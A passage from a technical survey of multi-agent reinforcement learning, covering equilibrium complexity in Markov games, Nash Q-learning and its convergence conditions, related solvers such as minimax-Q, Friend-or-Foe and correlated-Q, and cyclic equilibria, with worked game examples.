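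A CCE doesn't guarantee good payoffs either. It does guarantee each agent at least the payoff it could secure by committing to one policy while the others tried to minimize that payoff. In the concert game that floor is 2/3, the same payoff each player gets in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The floor can be low even when the players' interests agree completely. Anagnostides and colleagues use a game in which both players earn 1 if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1/2 if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. Playing the worse pair is a Nash equilibrium, and therefore also a CE and a CCE, but it gives both players half of what they could have earned.

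Poor outcomes can be Nash equilibria, so using a stronger equilibrium type doesn't rule them out. The equilibrium that the normal-form algorithm finds, for example, depends on the order in which it tries the payoff guesses. If it tries player 1's values from low to high in the example game, it stops at the first equilibrium it finds in the second state, which is worth about 2/3 to player 1. In a one-state game, a linear program can find the CE or CCE with the highest total payoff. With several steps, picking the best equilibrium state by state may not give the best one overall, because the choice in a later state changes what agents want to do earlier.

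The table below shows what can be computed when the game is known. "Polynomial" means polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the size of the full payoff and transition tables, which grow exponentially with the number of agents. The entries for stationary policies are for discounted games. They require an equilibrium from every state, except the potential-game entry, which requires one only from the starting distribution. A dash marks a case that none of these works covers.

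| Equilibrium | Markov policy, finite horizon | Stationary Markov policy, discounted | History or shared seed allowed, finite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, any game | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Nash, turn-based game | Polynomial | PPAD-hard | Polynomial |
| Nash, two-player zero-sum game | Polynomial | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor | Polynomial |
| Nash, Markov potential game | Polynomial | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor | Polynomial |
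| CE | Polynomial | PPAD-hard | Polynomial |
| CCE | Polynomial | PPAD-hard, even with a single controller | Polynomial |
| Normal-form CE | Polynomial for a fixed number of agents | – | Polynomial for a fixed number of agents |

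## Nash Q-learning: a table entry for every joint action

Nash Q-learning replaces the maximum over the next state's entries in the Q-learning target with the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at that state. Littman's worst-case rule had already done this for two players with opposed interests. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Wellman, 1998) extended the method to general-sum games. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gave the version that later work usually cites, with a narrower convergence theorem.

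To find an equilibrium in a general-sum game, a player needs everyone's payoffs, and it can't get its opponent's by changing the signs in its own table as it could in a zero-sum game. Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, the summary of a doctoral thesis, assumes that players don't know each other's payoff functions but see each other's actions and rewards as they play. Each player therefore learns two tables for every state, one for its own Q-values and one for its opponent's.

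### The algorithm

Hu and Wellman worked with games that have no last step and a discount factor $\gamma$. With $m$ agents, each agent does the following:

1. It sets up a table $Q_j(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ for every agent $j$, including itself, and fills the tables with starting values such as zero.
2. In state $s$ it takes an action. It then observes the joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$, every agent's reward $r_j$, and the next state $s'$.
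3. It looks up $s'$ in all $m$ tables. Together they form the stage game at $s'$. The agent computes a Nash equilibrium of this game and each agent's expected payoff in it, $\mathrm{Nash}_j(Q(s'))$.
4. It updates one entry in each table:

$$Q_j(s, \boldsymbol{a}) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q_j(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \alpha \left[ r_j + \gamma\, \mathrm{Nash}_j(Q(s')) \right] \quad \text{for every agent } j.$$

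With a single agent, the equilibrium is the best action, and the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning. In a finite-horizon game, each step has its own set of tables, the rule has no $\gamma$, and the target at step $h$ uses the tables for step $h+1$.

The agents never exchange tables. Player 1 computes its own version of player 2's table, while player 2 does the same calculation separately. The two versions agree if both players start from the same values, use the same learning rates, and get the same equilibrium from their solvers.

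While learning, the agents also don't have to play the equilibria they compute. The target depends on the equilibrium of the next state's stage game, whatever the agents do there, so they can even act at random, as long as they keep trying every joint action in every state.

Each agent stores $m \times S \times A_1 \times \dots \times A_m$ numbers, or $H$ times as many if the tables differ from step to step. In the example game, that is only 12 numbers, because each agent keeps both players' values for two joint actions in the first state and four in the second. With 1,000 states and ten actions per agent, each agent stores 200,000 numbers if there are two agents and $10^{14}$ if there are ten. The agents must also visit each combination of state and joint action often enough to learn its value.

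### One backup in the example game

Suppose both players have already learned the second state exactly, so their entries there match the concert payoffs. Their entries for entering are both still 1, and the learning rate is 1/2. Player 1 enters and gets a reward of 0, and both players update their entries for entering. The stage game at the next state has three Nash equilibria, so the updated entries depend on which one the solver returns. Stopping is worth 5/4 to player 1.

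| Equilibrium returned | Targets (player 1, player 2) | New entries for entering | Player 1's better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Bach | 2, 1 | 3/2, 1 | Enter |
| Both play Stravinsky | 1, 2 | 1, 3/2 | Stop |
| Both randomize independently | 2/3, 2/3 | 5/6, 5/6 | Stop |

The players have seen the same data in all three rows. More data won't remove the difference between the rows, since repeating the update only moves player 1's entry closer to 2, 1 or 2/3.

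A different problem arises if the solver alternates between the Bach and Stravinsky equilibria. If the learning rate averages the targets, player 1's Q-value for entering settles at 3/2, which is player 1's value under the fair coin but not in any Nash equilibrium of the second state.

The outcome is worse if the players' solvers return different equilibria. Suppose player 1's solver returns Bach and player 2's returns Stravinsky. Player 1 values entering at 2, so it enters and plays Bach. Player 2 plays Stravinsky, and both get 0, although player 1 could have had 5/4 by stopping. More experience doesn't correct this mistake, because both players already have the correct entry, 0, for the mismatch, and player 1's target for entering is still 2, the value of the equilibrium its solver found.

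### Why the proof needs a contraction

The values that Nash Q-learning is looking for satisfy the equation

$$Q_i^*(s, \boldsymbol{a}) = r_i(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})\, \mathrm{Nash}_i(Q^*(s')).$$

The convergence proof compares two sets of tables, $Q$ and $Q'$, before and after a backup, which replaces every entry with the right-hand side of this equation. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between matching entries before the backup. If a backup always shrinks this difference to at most $\gamma\delta$, it is a contraction, and repeated backups converge to $Q^*$ from any starting tables. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten backups reduce the error to at most 35% of its original size. Real updates are noisy because they use one sampled next state instead of the sum. The standard theory of Q-learning still gives convergence for a contraction if the agents visit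 every state and joint action infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

For the backup to be a contraction, changing each entry of the stage game by at most δ must change its value by at most δ. The maximum in ordinary Q-learning meets this requirement, but Nash values in general don't. In the concert game, the same table gives player 1 a value of 2 or 1, so the value can change by 1 even when no entry changes.

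In games with a last step, convergence doesn't require a contraction, because the tables for each step depend only on those for the next step, so errors can't return to the step where they arose. But the solver's values must still converge once the tables do.

Hu and Wellman therefore restrict the stage games. They use two special kinds of equilibrium, which *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines formally. A global optimum gives every agent the highest payoff that it could get from any joint strategy. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent would lose if the other agents deviated. As *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) restates the 2003 theorem, Nash Q-learning converges if one of two conditions holds:

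- every stage game that comes up during learning has a global optimum, and the agents use its payoffs in their updates;
- every stage game that comes up during learning has a saddle point, and the agents use its payoffs in their updates.

When each stage game has a global optimum, an agent's stage-game value is the largest entry in its own table for that state, so the convergence argument for ordinary Q-learning also applies here.

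Saddle points take one more step. Let $(x, y)$ be a saddle point of the stage game with payoffs $Q$, and $(x', y')$ a saddle point of the one with payoffs $Q'$, where no entry differs by more than δ. If $Q_1(x, y)$ is player 1's expected payoff, then

$$Q_1(x, y) \;\le\; Q_1(x, y') \;\le\; Q_1'(x, y') + \delta \;\le\; Q_1'(x', y') + \delta.$$

The first inequality holds because player 1's payoff doesn't fall when player 2 deviates from a saddle point. The second holds because the entries differ by at most δ, and the third because $x'$ is a best response to $y'$. Swapping the two games gives the same bound in the other direction, so the values differ by at most δ.

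If the two games are identical, δ is 0 and the argument shows that all saddle points of a stage game have the same value. All its global optima have the same value too, as *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) notes. So if there are several equilibria of the required kind, the tables will be the same whichever one the solver returns. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) uses the same kind of argument for agents that care about risk as well as average reward.

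### Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 theorem had a looser condition, which let each stage game have either kind of equilibrium. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling (2000) showed that the proof was incomplete and gave a counterexample to the lemma that the backup is a contraction. Two stage games with nearly equal payoffs show the problem:

| Joint action (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in game X | Payoffs in game Y |
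|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.8 |
| Defect, defect | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

In game X, cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to cooperate, and it is a global optimum because it gives both players their highest payoff. Game Y is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is always better. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, and it is a saddle point because a defecting player's payoff rises from 0.9 to 1.1 if the other switches to cooperating.

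The games' entries differ by at most 0.1, but their equilibrium values differ by 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a backup increases the difference from 0.1 to 0.18. The backup increases the difference whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2.

If we start from game X, the argument fails at the first inequality in the chain, which requires that player 1 not lose when player 2 stops cooperating. Player 1's payoff actually drops from 1.1 to 0.9. Each game has only one equilibrium, so a better rule for choosing among equilibria wouldn't help.

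Bowling also proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma is true and examined which games satisfy them. The 2003 theorem rules out the mixture by requiring the same kind of equilibrium in every stage game throughout learning.

### Few games meet the condition

The concert game meets neither condition. It has no global optimum, because player 1 does best when both play Bach and player 2 does best when both play Stravinsky. None of its equilibria is a saddle point. If both play Bach and player 2 deviates, player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 0, and player 2's deviation from the Stravinsky equilibrium also lowers player 1's payoff. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays Bach two thirds of the time and gets 2/3. If player 2 switched to always playing Stravinsky, player 1 would get only 1/3.

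The condition must also hold for the estimated tables during learning, which makes it hard to check in advance. Suppose the players start with zeros in the second state and first match on Bach. Their entries for that pair become positive, so the stage game has a global optimum. If they then match on Stravinsky once, with the same learning rate, the two players' largest entries are for different pairs, and the condition fails after two updates.

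Two familiar kinds of game meet this condition throughout learning. If all agents share one reward and start with identical tables, the tables remain identical, and the joint action with the largest entry is a global optimum. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is a saddle point, and the stage games stay zero-sum as long as one player's table starts as the negative of the other's. Most general-sum games, which Nash Q-learning was designed for, lie somewhere between these cases of pure teamwork and pure conflict.

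The condition also means that an agent doesn't need tables for the others or an equilibrium solver. If every stage game has a global optimum, an agent only needs the largest entry in its own table. With two players and saddle points, player 1's equilibrium strategy guarantees it the equilibrium payoff, and player 2's strategy stops it from getting more. That payoff is therefore player 1's best worst-case value, which it can compute from its own table, as in Littman's zero-sum method. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, which analyses a similar restriction, also concludes that the equilibrium calculation in Nash Q-learning is unnecessary.

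Some later work also requires this condition. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) proves a finite-sample guarantee for a variant called Delayed Nash Q-learning, but it still relies on global optima or saddle points.

### The two grid games

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for Nash Q-learning to converge, but they may not be necessary. Hu and Wellman tested this with two small games. In both, two players start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and move one square at a time. If they try to enter the same square, they collide and stay where they are.

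In the first game, each player has to reach the opposite top corner. The players can do this without getting in each other's way, and every equilibrium gives them the same values, so the equilibrium Q-function is unique. The equilibrium policy need not be unique, because several pairs of routes can be equally short.

In the second game, both players try to reach one goal in the middle of the top row. The reliable route starts with a sideways step into the middle of the bottom row, but only one player can take it at a time. A player who goes straight up from the corner must cross a barrier and gets through only half the time. A player with the reliable route to itself has roughly twice the expected payoff of the other. This game has three equilibrium Q-functions. One player has the reliable route in the first, the other player has it in the second, and the third treats the players alike.

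In both grid games, the stage games that came up during learning violated the theorem's condition. Learning still converged every time in the first game but sometimes failed to in the second. The condition is therefore not necessary for convergence, and the number of equilibrium Q-functions seems to predict convergence better. That fits the 1998 paper, which recommended the algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium and said it should be combined with other learning techniques when there were several. But two games on a nine-square board are weak evidence for a general rule, and it is hard to tell whether a larger game has a unique equilibrium Q-function before solving it.

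Hu and Wellman also compared their method with single-agent Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other's actions. In tests after training, players using Nash Q-learning were more likely to follow a jointly optimal path. Both players also did better if at least one of them used Nash Q-learning than if neither did. This is probably because a player that accounts for the other's moves causes fewer collisions, which delay both players. Hu and Wellman also built an online version, which had to earn rewards while learning, and it performed better when it balanced exploration with exploitation.

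### A later test against other methods

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, got much worse results from Nash Q-learning. They compared it with their own algorithm, ON-SGSP, which adjusts each agent's policy gradually and never solves a stage game. Their first test was a game with a single state, two players and three actions each, repeated for 10,000 stages with a discount factor of 0.8:

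| | Player 2: $a_1$ | Player 2: $a_2$ | Player 2: $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: $a_1$** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| **Player 1: $a_2$** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Player 1: $a_3$** | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The payoff table has two Nash equilibria. Both players can choose $a_3$ and get 1 each, or both can randomize equally between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and get 1/2 each. These were the results of 100 runs:

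| Outcome | Nash Q-learning | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillated or ended at a strategy that is not a Nash equilibrium | 95 | 0 |
| Both randomize between $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 2 | 99 |
| Both play $a_3$ | 3 | 1 |

The equilibrium at $a_3$ is a global optimum, because no payoff in the table is above 1. But the theorem only applies if the partly learned stage games also have a global optimum and the agents use it in every update. A solver that returns the first equilibrium it finds may not choose the global optimum, and the players fill in their tables in a random order, which can produce stage games without one. ON-SGSP was much more reliable, though it nearly always found the equilibrium that gives each player half as much.

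In the second, much larger test, two agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid, with a penalty that grew steeply with the distance between them. Each state was a pair of positions, which gave 810,000 states. After about 20 million iterations, ON-SGSP had brought the agents within a 4-by-4 area. After about 50 million, Nash Q-learning had only brought them within an 8-by-8 area, and its strategy had still not settled. Those 50 million iterations took nearly 50 hours, compared with about 42 minutes for ON-SGSP, because Nash Q-learning had to compute an equilibrium at every iteration.

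Both agents receive the same reward in this game, so it is a team game, one of the few kinds that can meet the theorem's condition. The size of the table more likely explains the poor result. Each agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, so there are about 19 million combinations of state and joint action. In 50 million iterations, the agents could visit each one fewer than three times on average.

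## What the stage-game solver has to supply

Nash Q-learning belongs to a family of rules that keep one table entry per joint action and all update it in the same way:

$$Q_i(s, \boldsymbol{a}) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q_i(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \alpha \left[ r_i + \gamma\, \mathrm{Val}_i(s') \right].$$

These algorithms differ only in the solver, the subroutine that takes the stage game at the next state $s'$ and returns a value $\mathrm{Val}_i(s')$ for each agent. The solver determines whether the tables converge, what they converge to, and whether the agents can use the result to play an equilibrium.

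### Assuming the worst or the best

The oldest of these solvers is the worst-case rule that Littman proposed in 1994 under the name minimax-Q. For player 1 in a two-player game it returns

$$\mathrm{Val}_1(s') = \max_{x}\, \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} x(a_1)\, Q_1(s', a_1, a_2),$$

where $x$ is a mixture of player 1's actions. A linear program finds it by looking for the largest number $v$ such that some mixture earns at least $v$ against every action of player 2.

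Littman couldn't prove at the time that minimax-Q converges. Littman and Szepesvári's *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996) later proved this by showing that such a rule converges if its solver is a non-expansion, given the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. A non-expansion meets the previous section's requirement that the value never change by more than the largest change in the entries. Minimax qualifies because no mixture's guaranteed payoff changes by more than that, so the best guaranteed payoff doesn't either. The maximum, the mean and the median also qualify. The Boltzmann average, a softened maximum that gives better actions exponentially more weight, does not.

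This proof needs only the agent's own table, so the rule also converges in general-sum games. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, built on this. Someone tells each agent in advance whether the other is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the agent uses the minimax value. With a friend, it uses the largest entry in its own table:

$$\mathrm{Val}_1(s') = \max_{a_1, a_2} Q_1(s', a_1, a_2).$$

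Neither version requires an agent to see the other's rewards, and the tables always converge. But the limits are equilibrium values only under the conditions from the previous section, a global optimum for friends or a saddle point for foes. The example game has neither:

| Rule both players use | Player 1's value for the second state | Player 1's first move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 2 | Enter | Player 1 plays Bach, player 2 plays Stravinsky, and both get 0 |
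| Foe-Q | 2/3 | Stop | Player 1 gets 5/4 |

The Foe-Q result isn't an equilibrium. Player 2's worst-case plan for the second state plays Bach two thirds of the time, which guarantees player 2 a payoff of 2/3. Against that plan, player 1 could enter, play Bach and get 4/3, so the equilibrium gap is 1/12.

Agents that share one reward can still fail to coordinate. If two joint actions are equally good, each agent may pick its part of a different one. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, designed optimal adaptive learning for this case, where agents must learn both the game and how to coordinate in it.

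### Correlated-Q and its four selection rules

Greenwald and Hall introduced correlated-Q learning in 2003. Its solver finds a correlated equilibrium $\sigma$ of the stage game and returns the agents' expected payoffs in it:

$$\mathrm{Val}_i(s') = \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \sigma(\boldsymbol{a})\, Q_i(s', \boldsymbol{a}), \qquad \sigma = f\big(Q_1(s'), \dots, Q_m(s')\big).$$

The method needs the function $f$ to select a correlated equilibrium because a stage game usually has infinitely many. Greenwald and Hall proposed four selection rules, and the concert game shows how they differ.

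| Rule | What it maximizes | Choice in the concert game | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Any mix of the two matches | Anything from 1 to 2 |
| Egalitarian | The smallest payoff | The fair coin | 3/2 |
| Republican | The largest payoff | Both play Bach, or both play Stravinsky | 2 or 1 |
| Libertarian | Each agent's own payoff, separately | Player 1 plays Bach, player 2 plays Stravinsky | 0 |

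Only the egalitarian rule gives one usable answer here. Under the utilitarian rule, the two matches tie because the payoffs in each add up to 3, so whether player 1 should enter depends on how the solver breaks ties. Under the libertarian rule, each agent finds the correlated equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part, so the players mismatch as two Friend-Q learners do.

Every agent's solver must therefore return the same equilibrium. As long as the agents' tables are identical, a fixed selection rule with a fixed way of breaking ties ensures this. The agents also need a common random signal to play the equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saw no reason to expect that the agents would have the signal that the computed equilibrium requires.

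In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that the method learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of small Markov games. According to Shoham and colleagues, the equilibria it reached in simulations were uncorrelated Nash equilibria, so we learn little from those tests about what correlation adds. Greenwald and colleagues also proved that some versions converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where the agents' interests coincide.

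Those two classes work because of the structure of their stage games. In a zero-sum stage game, all correlated equilibria have the minimax value, so the choice among them doesn't affect the update. With a shared reward, the utilitarian rule picks the largest entry. The update is therefore the same as in minimax-Q in the first case and Friend-Q in the second, and the non-expansion argument applies again. In other general-sum games, the proof can't rely on this equivalence.

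### What each call costs

Minimax-Q solves one linear program after every transition, or a million programs in one training run of the soccer experiment. Littman considered this a drawback. He suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, or that iterative methods could start from the previous solution, since each update changes the program only slightly. In games where players take turns, the program reduces to picking the largest or smallest Q-value.

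The stage-game solutions can be approximate. If an agent can gain up to η by deviating in each stage game, its gains can add up to $H\eta$ over an episode of $H$ steps, so the solver needs an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H$ to produce an ε-equilibrium. With ε = 0.1 and $H = 10$, that is 0.01 per stage game.

The size of the linear program depends on the type of equilibrium. A minimax program has one unknown per action of player 1, plus the guaranteed value $v$. CE and CCE programs have one unknown per joint action. These are the sizes with ten actions per agent, leaving out the conditions that make the unknowns a probability distribution:

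| Solver | Unknowns, 2 agents | Constraints, 2 agents | Unknowns, 10 agents | Constraints, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, zero-sum | 11 | 10 | – | – |
| CCE | 100 | 20 | $10^{10}$ | 100 |
| CE | 100 | 180 | $10^{10}$ | 900 |

The linear programs for CE and CCE are about as large as the Q-tables that define them, so an agent that can store and fill the tables can usually solve the programs too. The selection rules add little computation. The utilitarian rule is a linear objective, the egalitarian rule needs one more variable, and the republican rule needs one program per agent.

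The standard method for computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player stage game is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which gives every action of both players a label. A mixed strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it never uses and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. If the two strategies together have all the labels, each action is either unused or a best response, so the pair is an equilibrium. The algorithm starts from an artificial pair that has every label because neither player uses any action. It drops one label, then repeatedly picks up a new label and drops the duplicate until it picks up the label it first dropped.

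Lemke–Howson is often fast in practice but takes exponentially many steps on some games, which fits the problem's PPAD-hardness. The path it follows is an instance of End of the Line, and it returns whichever equilibrium lies at the end of that path. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is harder still, and is NP-hard even for two players. With three or more players, an agent's payoff from an action depends on products of its opponents' probabilities, so it is no longer linear in their strategies taken jointly, and solvers usually rely on slower numerical methods.

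### Small changes in the tables, large changes in the value

Even a solver that is fast, exact and the same for every agent can stop the tables from converging. An example is a solver that applies the utilitarian rule to two versions of the concert game.

| | Both play Bach | Both play Stravinsky | Mismatch | Utilitarian choice | Player 1's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | (2.01, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | Both play Bach | 2.01 |
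| Version Y | (2, 1) | (1, 2.01) | (0, 0) | Both play Stravinsky | 1 |

No entry differs by more than 0.01 between the two tables, but player 1's value differs by 1.01. If this stage game lies one step ahead and the discount factor is 0.9, their entries for entering differ by 0.909 after one backup. A contraction would have reduced the difference to at most 0.009. During learning, the entries contain errors larger than 0.01 for a long time, so the solver may switch between the two matches from one update to the next, moving player 1's target between about 2 and about 1.

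The egalitarian rule is stable here, and gives player 1 about 1.50 in both versions. But no selection rule is stable in every game, since in Bowling's counterexample the value jumped although each stage game had only one equilibrium. The jump can also be many times larger than the change in the entries, as in this pair, where cooperating gives the other player 1 and changes the cooperator's own payoff by a hundredth:

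| Joint action (player 1, player 2) | Cooperating earns 0.01 | Cooperating costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1.01, 1.01 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.01, 1 | −0.01, 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1, 0.01 | 1, −0.01 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first game, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and in the second, by defecting. Each game therefore has only one equilibrium, whether Nash, CE or CCE. Corresponding payoffs in the two games differ by at most 0.02, but the equilibrium value drops from 1.01 to 0. The value computed by any solver that returns an exact equilibrium must change by the same amount.

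### Games whose Q-values don't determine the policy

In the cases so far, the tables could have held the right answer if learning had reached it. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives discounted games where even the exact Q-values of an equilibrium aren't enough to recover its policy.

Their example has two players, two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2. The player whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other player.

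| Move | Next state | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send, because it earns 3 each time the turn comes back to it. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, and then player 1 prefers to send. The only stationary equilibrium is random, with player 1 sending two thirds of the time and player 2 sending 5/12 of the time.

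In that equilibrium, player 1's Q-value in state 1 is 4 for both keeping and sending. The two have to be equal, or player 1 wouldn't randomize. But when they are equal, every probability of sending is an equilibrium of the stage game. The right probability is 2/3 because it makes player 2 indifferent in state 2, and the stage game at state 1 doesn't contain that information.

A second game differs from the first only in player 2's reward, which is 1/2 instead of 0 when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends. In its only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, but all eight Q-values are the same. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different stationary equilibrium. A solver given only the Q-values must return the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them, whatever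 its selection rule.

The state values do differ, with state 1 worth 16/3 to player 2 in the original game and 14/3 in its twin. A learner that stored state values next to its Q-values might therefore be able to recover the policy. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility but don't pursue it.

Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the backup to all entries using the known rewards and transitions, does not converge in the original game. If all values start at zero, the solver's choices for players 1 and 2 are (keep, keep), (send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send), and then (keep, keep) again. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, from this starting point, the values don't converge to those of the stationary equilibrium, whatever equilibrium-selection rule the solver uses. The Friend-Q and Foe-Q versions of value iteration converge in games of this type, but to policies that are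 not equilibria.

### Cyclic equilibria

The cycle itself turns out to be useful. A cyclic policy is a list of stationary policies that the agents play in turn, starting again when they reach the end. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, gave an example with simple numbers. Player 1 again moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can send the turn to the other or quit. Quitting ends the game, with payoffs of (1, −2) if player 1 quits and (2, −1) if player 2 does. With a discount factor of 2/3, this four-step cycle is an equilibrium:

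| Step in the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quits | Sends | (1, −2) | (8/9, −4/9) |
| 2 | Sends | Sends | (4/3, −2/3) | (8/9, −4/9) |
| 3 | Sends | Quits | (4/3, −2/3) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | Quits | Quits | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |

At step 3, for example, player 2 loses 1 by quitting. If it sent the turn back instead, player 1 would quit at step 4, and player 2 would lose 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. At step 2, player 2 does better by sending the turn back, because player 1 will return it at step 3 and player 2 can then quit at step 4, losing only 4/9 after two rounds of discounting.

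Value iteration computes values backwards in time, so the agents play its policies in reverse order. If the values return to within ε of their earlier values after $k$ iterations, the resulting cycle is a cyclic correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds an exact cycle after finitely many iterations in every game of the keep-or-send type.

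They also tested random games with rewards between 0 and 99, deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 3/4. In turn-taking games with two to five states and up to ten actions, value iteration reached a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of cases. Of the games where it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic one, and in the rest value iteration did not find it. For games with simultaneous moves, they compared eight solvers: Friend, Foe, a utilitarian Nash solver and five correlated ones, including the republican rule, renamed plutocratic, and dictatorial rules that favour one designated player. With ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight converged to a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games, while the utilitarian correlated rule found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

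These are tiny games at a single, fairly low discount factor. A cyclic policy also requires all agents to keep track of the current step, and the cycle can be long. In the quitting game it has 4 steps at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999.

In games with a last step, each step has its own table, so value iteration can't cycle. But the Q-values still don't fully determine the policy. In the example game, player 1's Q-value for entering is 2 if the solver picked Bach, which is correct only if both players then play Bach. The Q-values in the second state are the concert payoffs whichever equilibrium the solver picked, so they don't show which one it was. A learner therefore has to store the policies its solver returned as well as the Q-values, or solve the stage games again with exactly the same rule.

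### Computing an equilibrium and learning to play

Shoham and colleagues questioned this approach in 2003. An equilibrium describes a situation that no agent wants to leave, but it doesn't tell an agent what to do before everyone has reached it. If there are several equilibria, the agents need an oracle to coordinate them, and Shoham and colleagues asked why agents with an oracle would need learning for coordination at all. They also doubted that agents playing one long game should aim for an equilibrium of each stage game.

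Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the last point with a game that two players repeat:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| **Player 1: Down** | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |

Down is always better for player 1 in a single round, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is Down and Left, and player 1 gets 2. But if player 1 keeps playing Up, an attentive opponent will switch to Right, and player 1 gets 3. An agent's actions also teach the others how to respond, and solving one stage game at a time leaves this out. Similarly, the equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, but the people who win tournaments try to predict their opponents instead.

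The 2006 article nevertheless accepts computing equilibria as one of five aims for research on multi-agent learning. It describes learning algorithms as a quick and simple way to do this, though usually not the most efficient. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, agrees that direct algorithms are often faster, but argues that learning is useful when the rules of the game are unknown or there is no known direct algorithm for that class of games. Littman similarly defends training a policy and then freezing it, since single-agent reinforcement learning is also supposed to produce a good policy that no longer learns.

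The self-play guarantees in this literature fit the computational aim because they concern the policy that training produces. That policy's equilibrium gap matters if the agents have different owners who can change them afterwards. If one designer controls every agent, as in a team of warehouse robots, Shoham and colleagues see little role for equilibrium analysis, because no agent can deviate and the designer cares only about the team's total reward.

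## Adding exploration: guarantees with joint-action tables

The convergence theorems for Nash Q-learning and related algorithms hold only in the limit. They assume that the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and they give no bound on the error after a finite number of episodes. Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis treats the numbers of states, actions and steps as constants, although in large problems those numbers largely determine how much data a learner needs.

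The assumption also leaves open how the agents get all those visits. Purely random play satisfies it but can be extremely slow. Consider a game with ten steps and two players with ten actions each. At every step, one of the 100 joint actions leads onwards and the other 99 lead to a dead end. Random players get through all ten steps about once in $10^{20}$ episodes, which takes roughly three million years at a million episodes a second. A learner that keeps track of what it has tried needs at most 1,000 episodes. It tries the joint actions at step 1 in turn until one works, repeats that one from then on, and does the same at each later step.

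### Optimism bonuses

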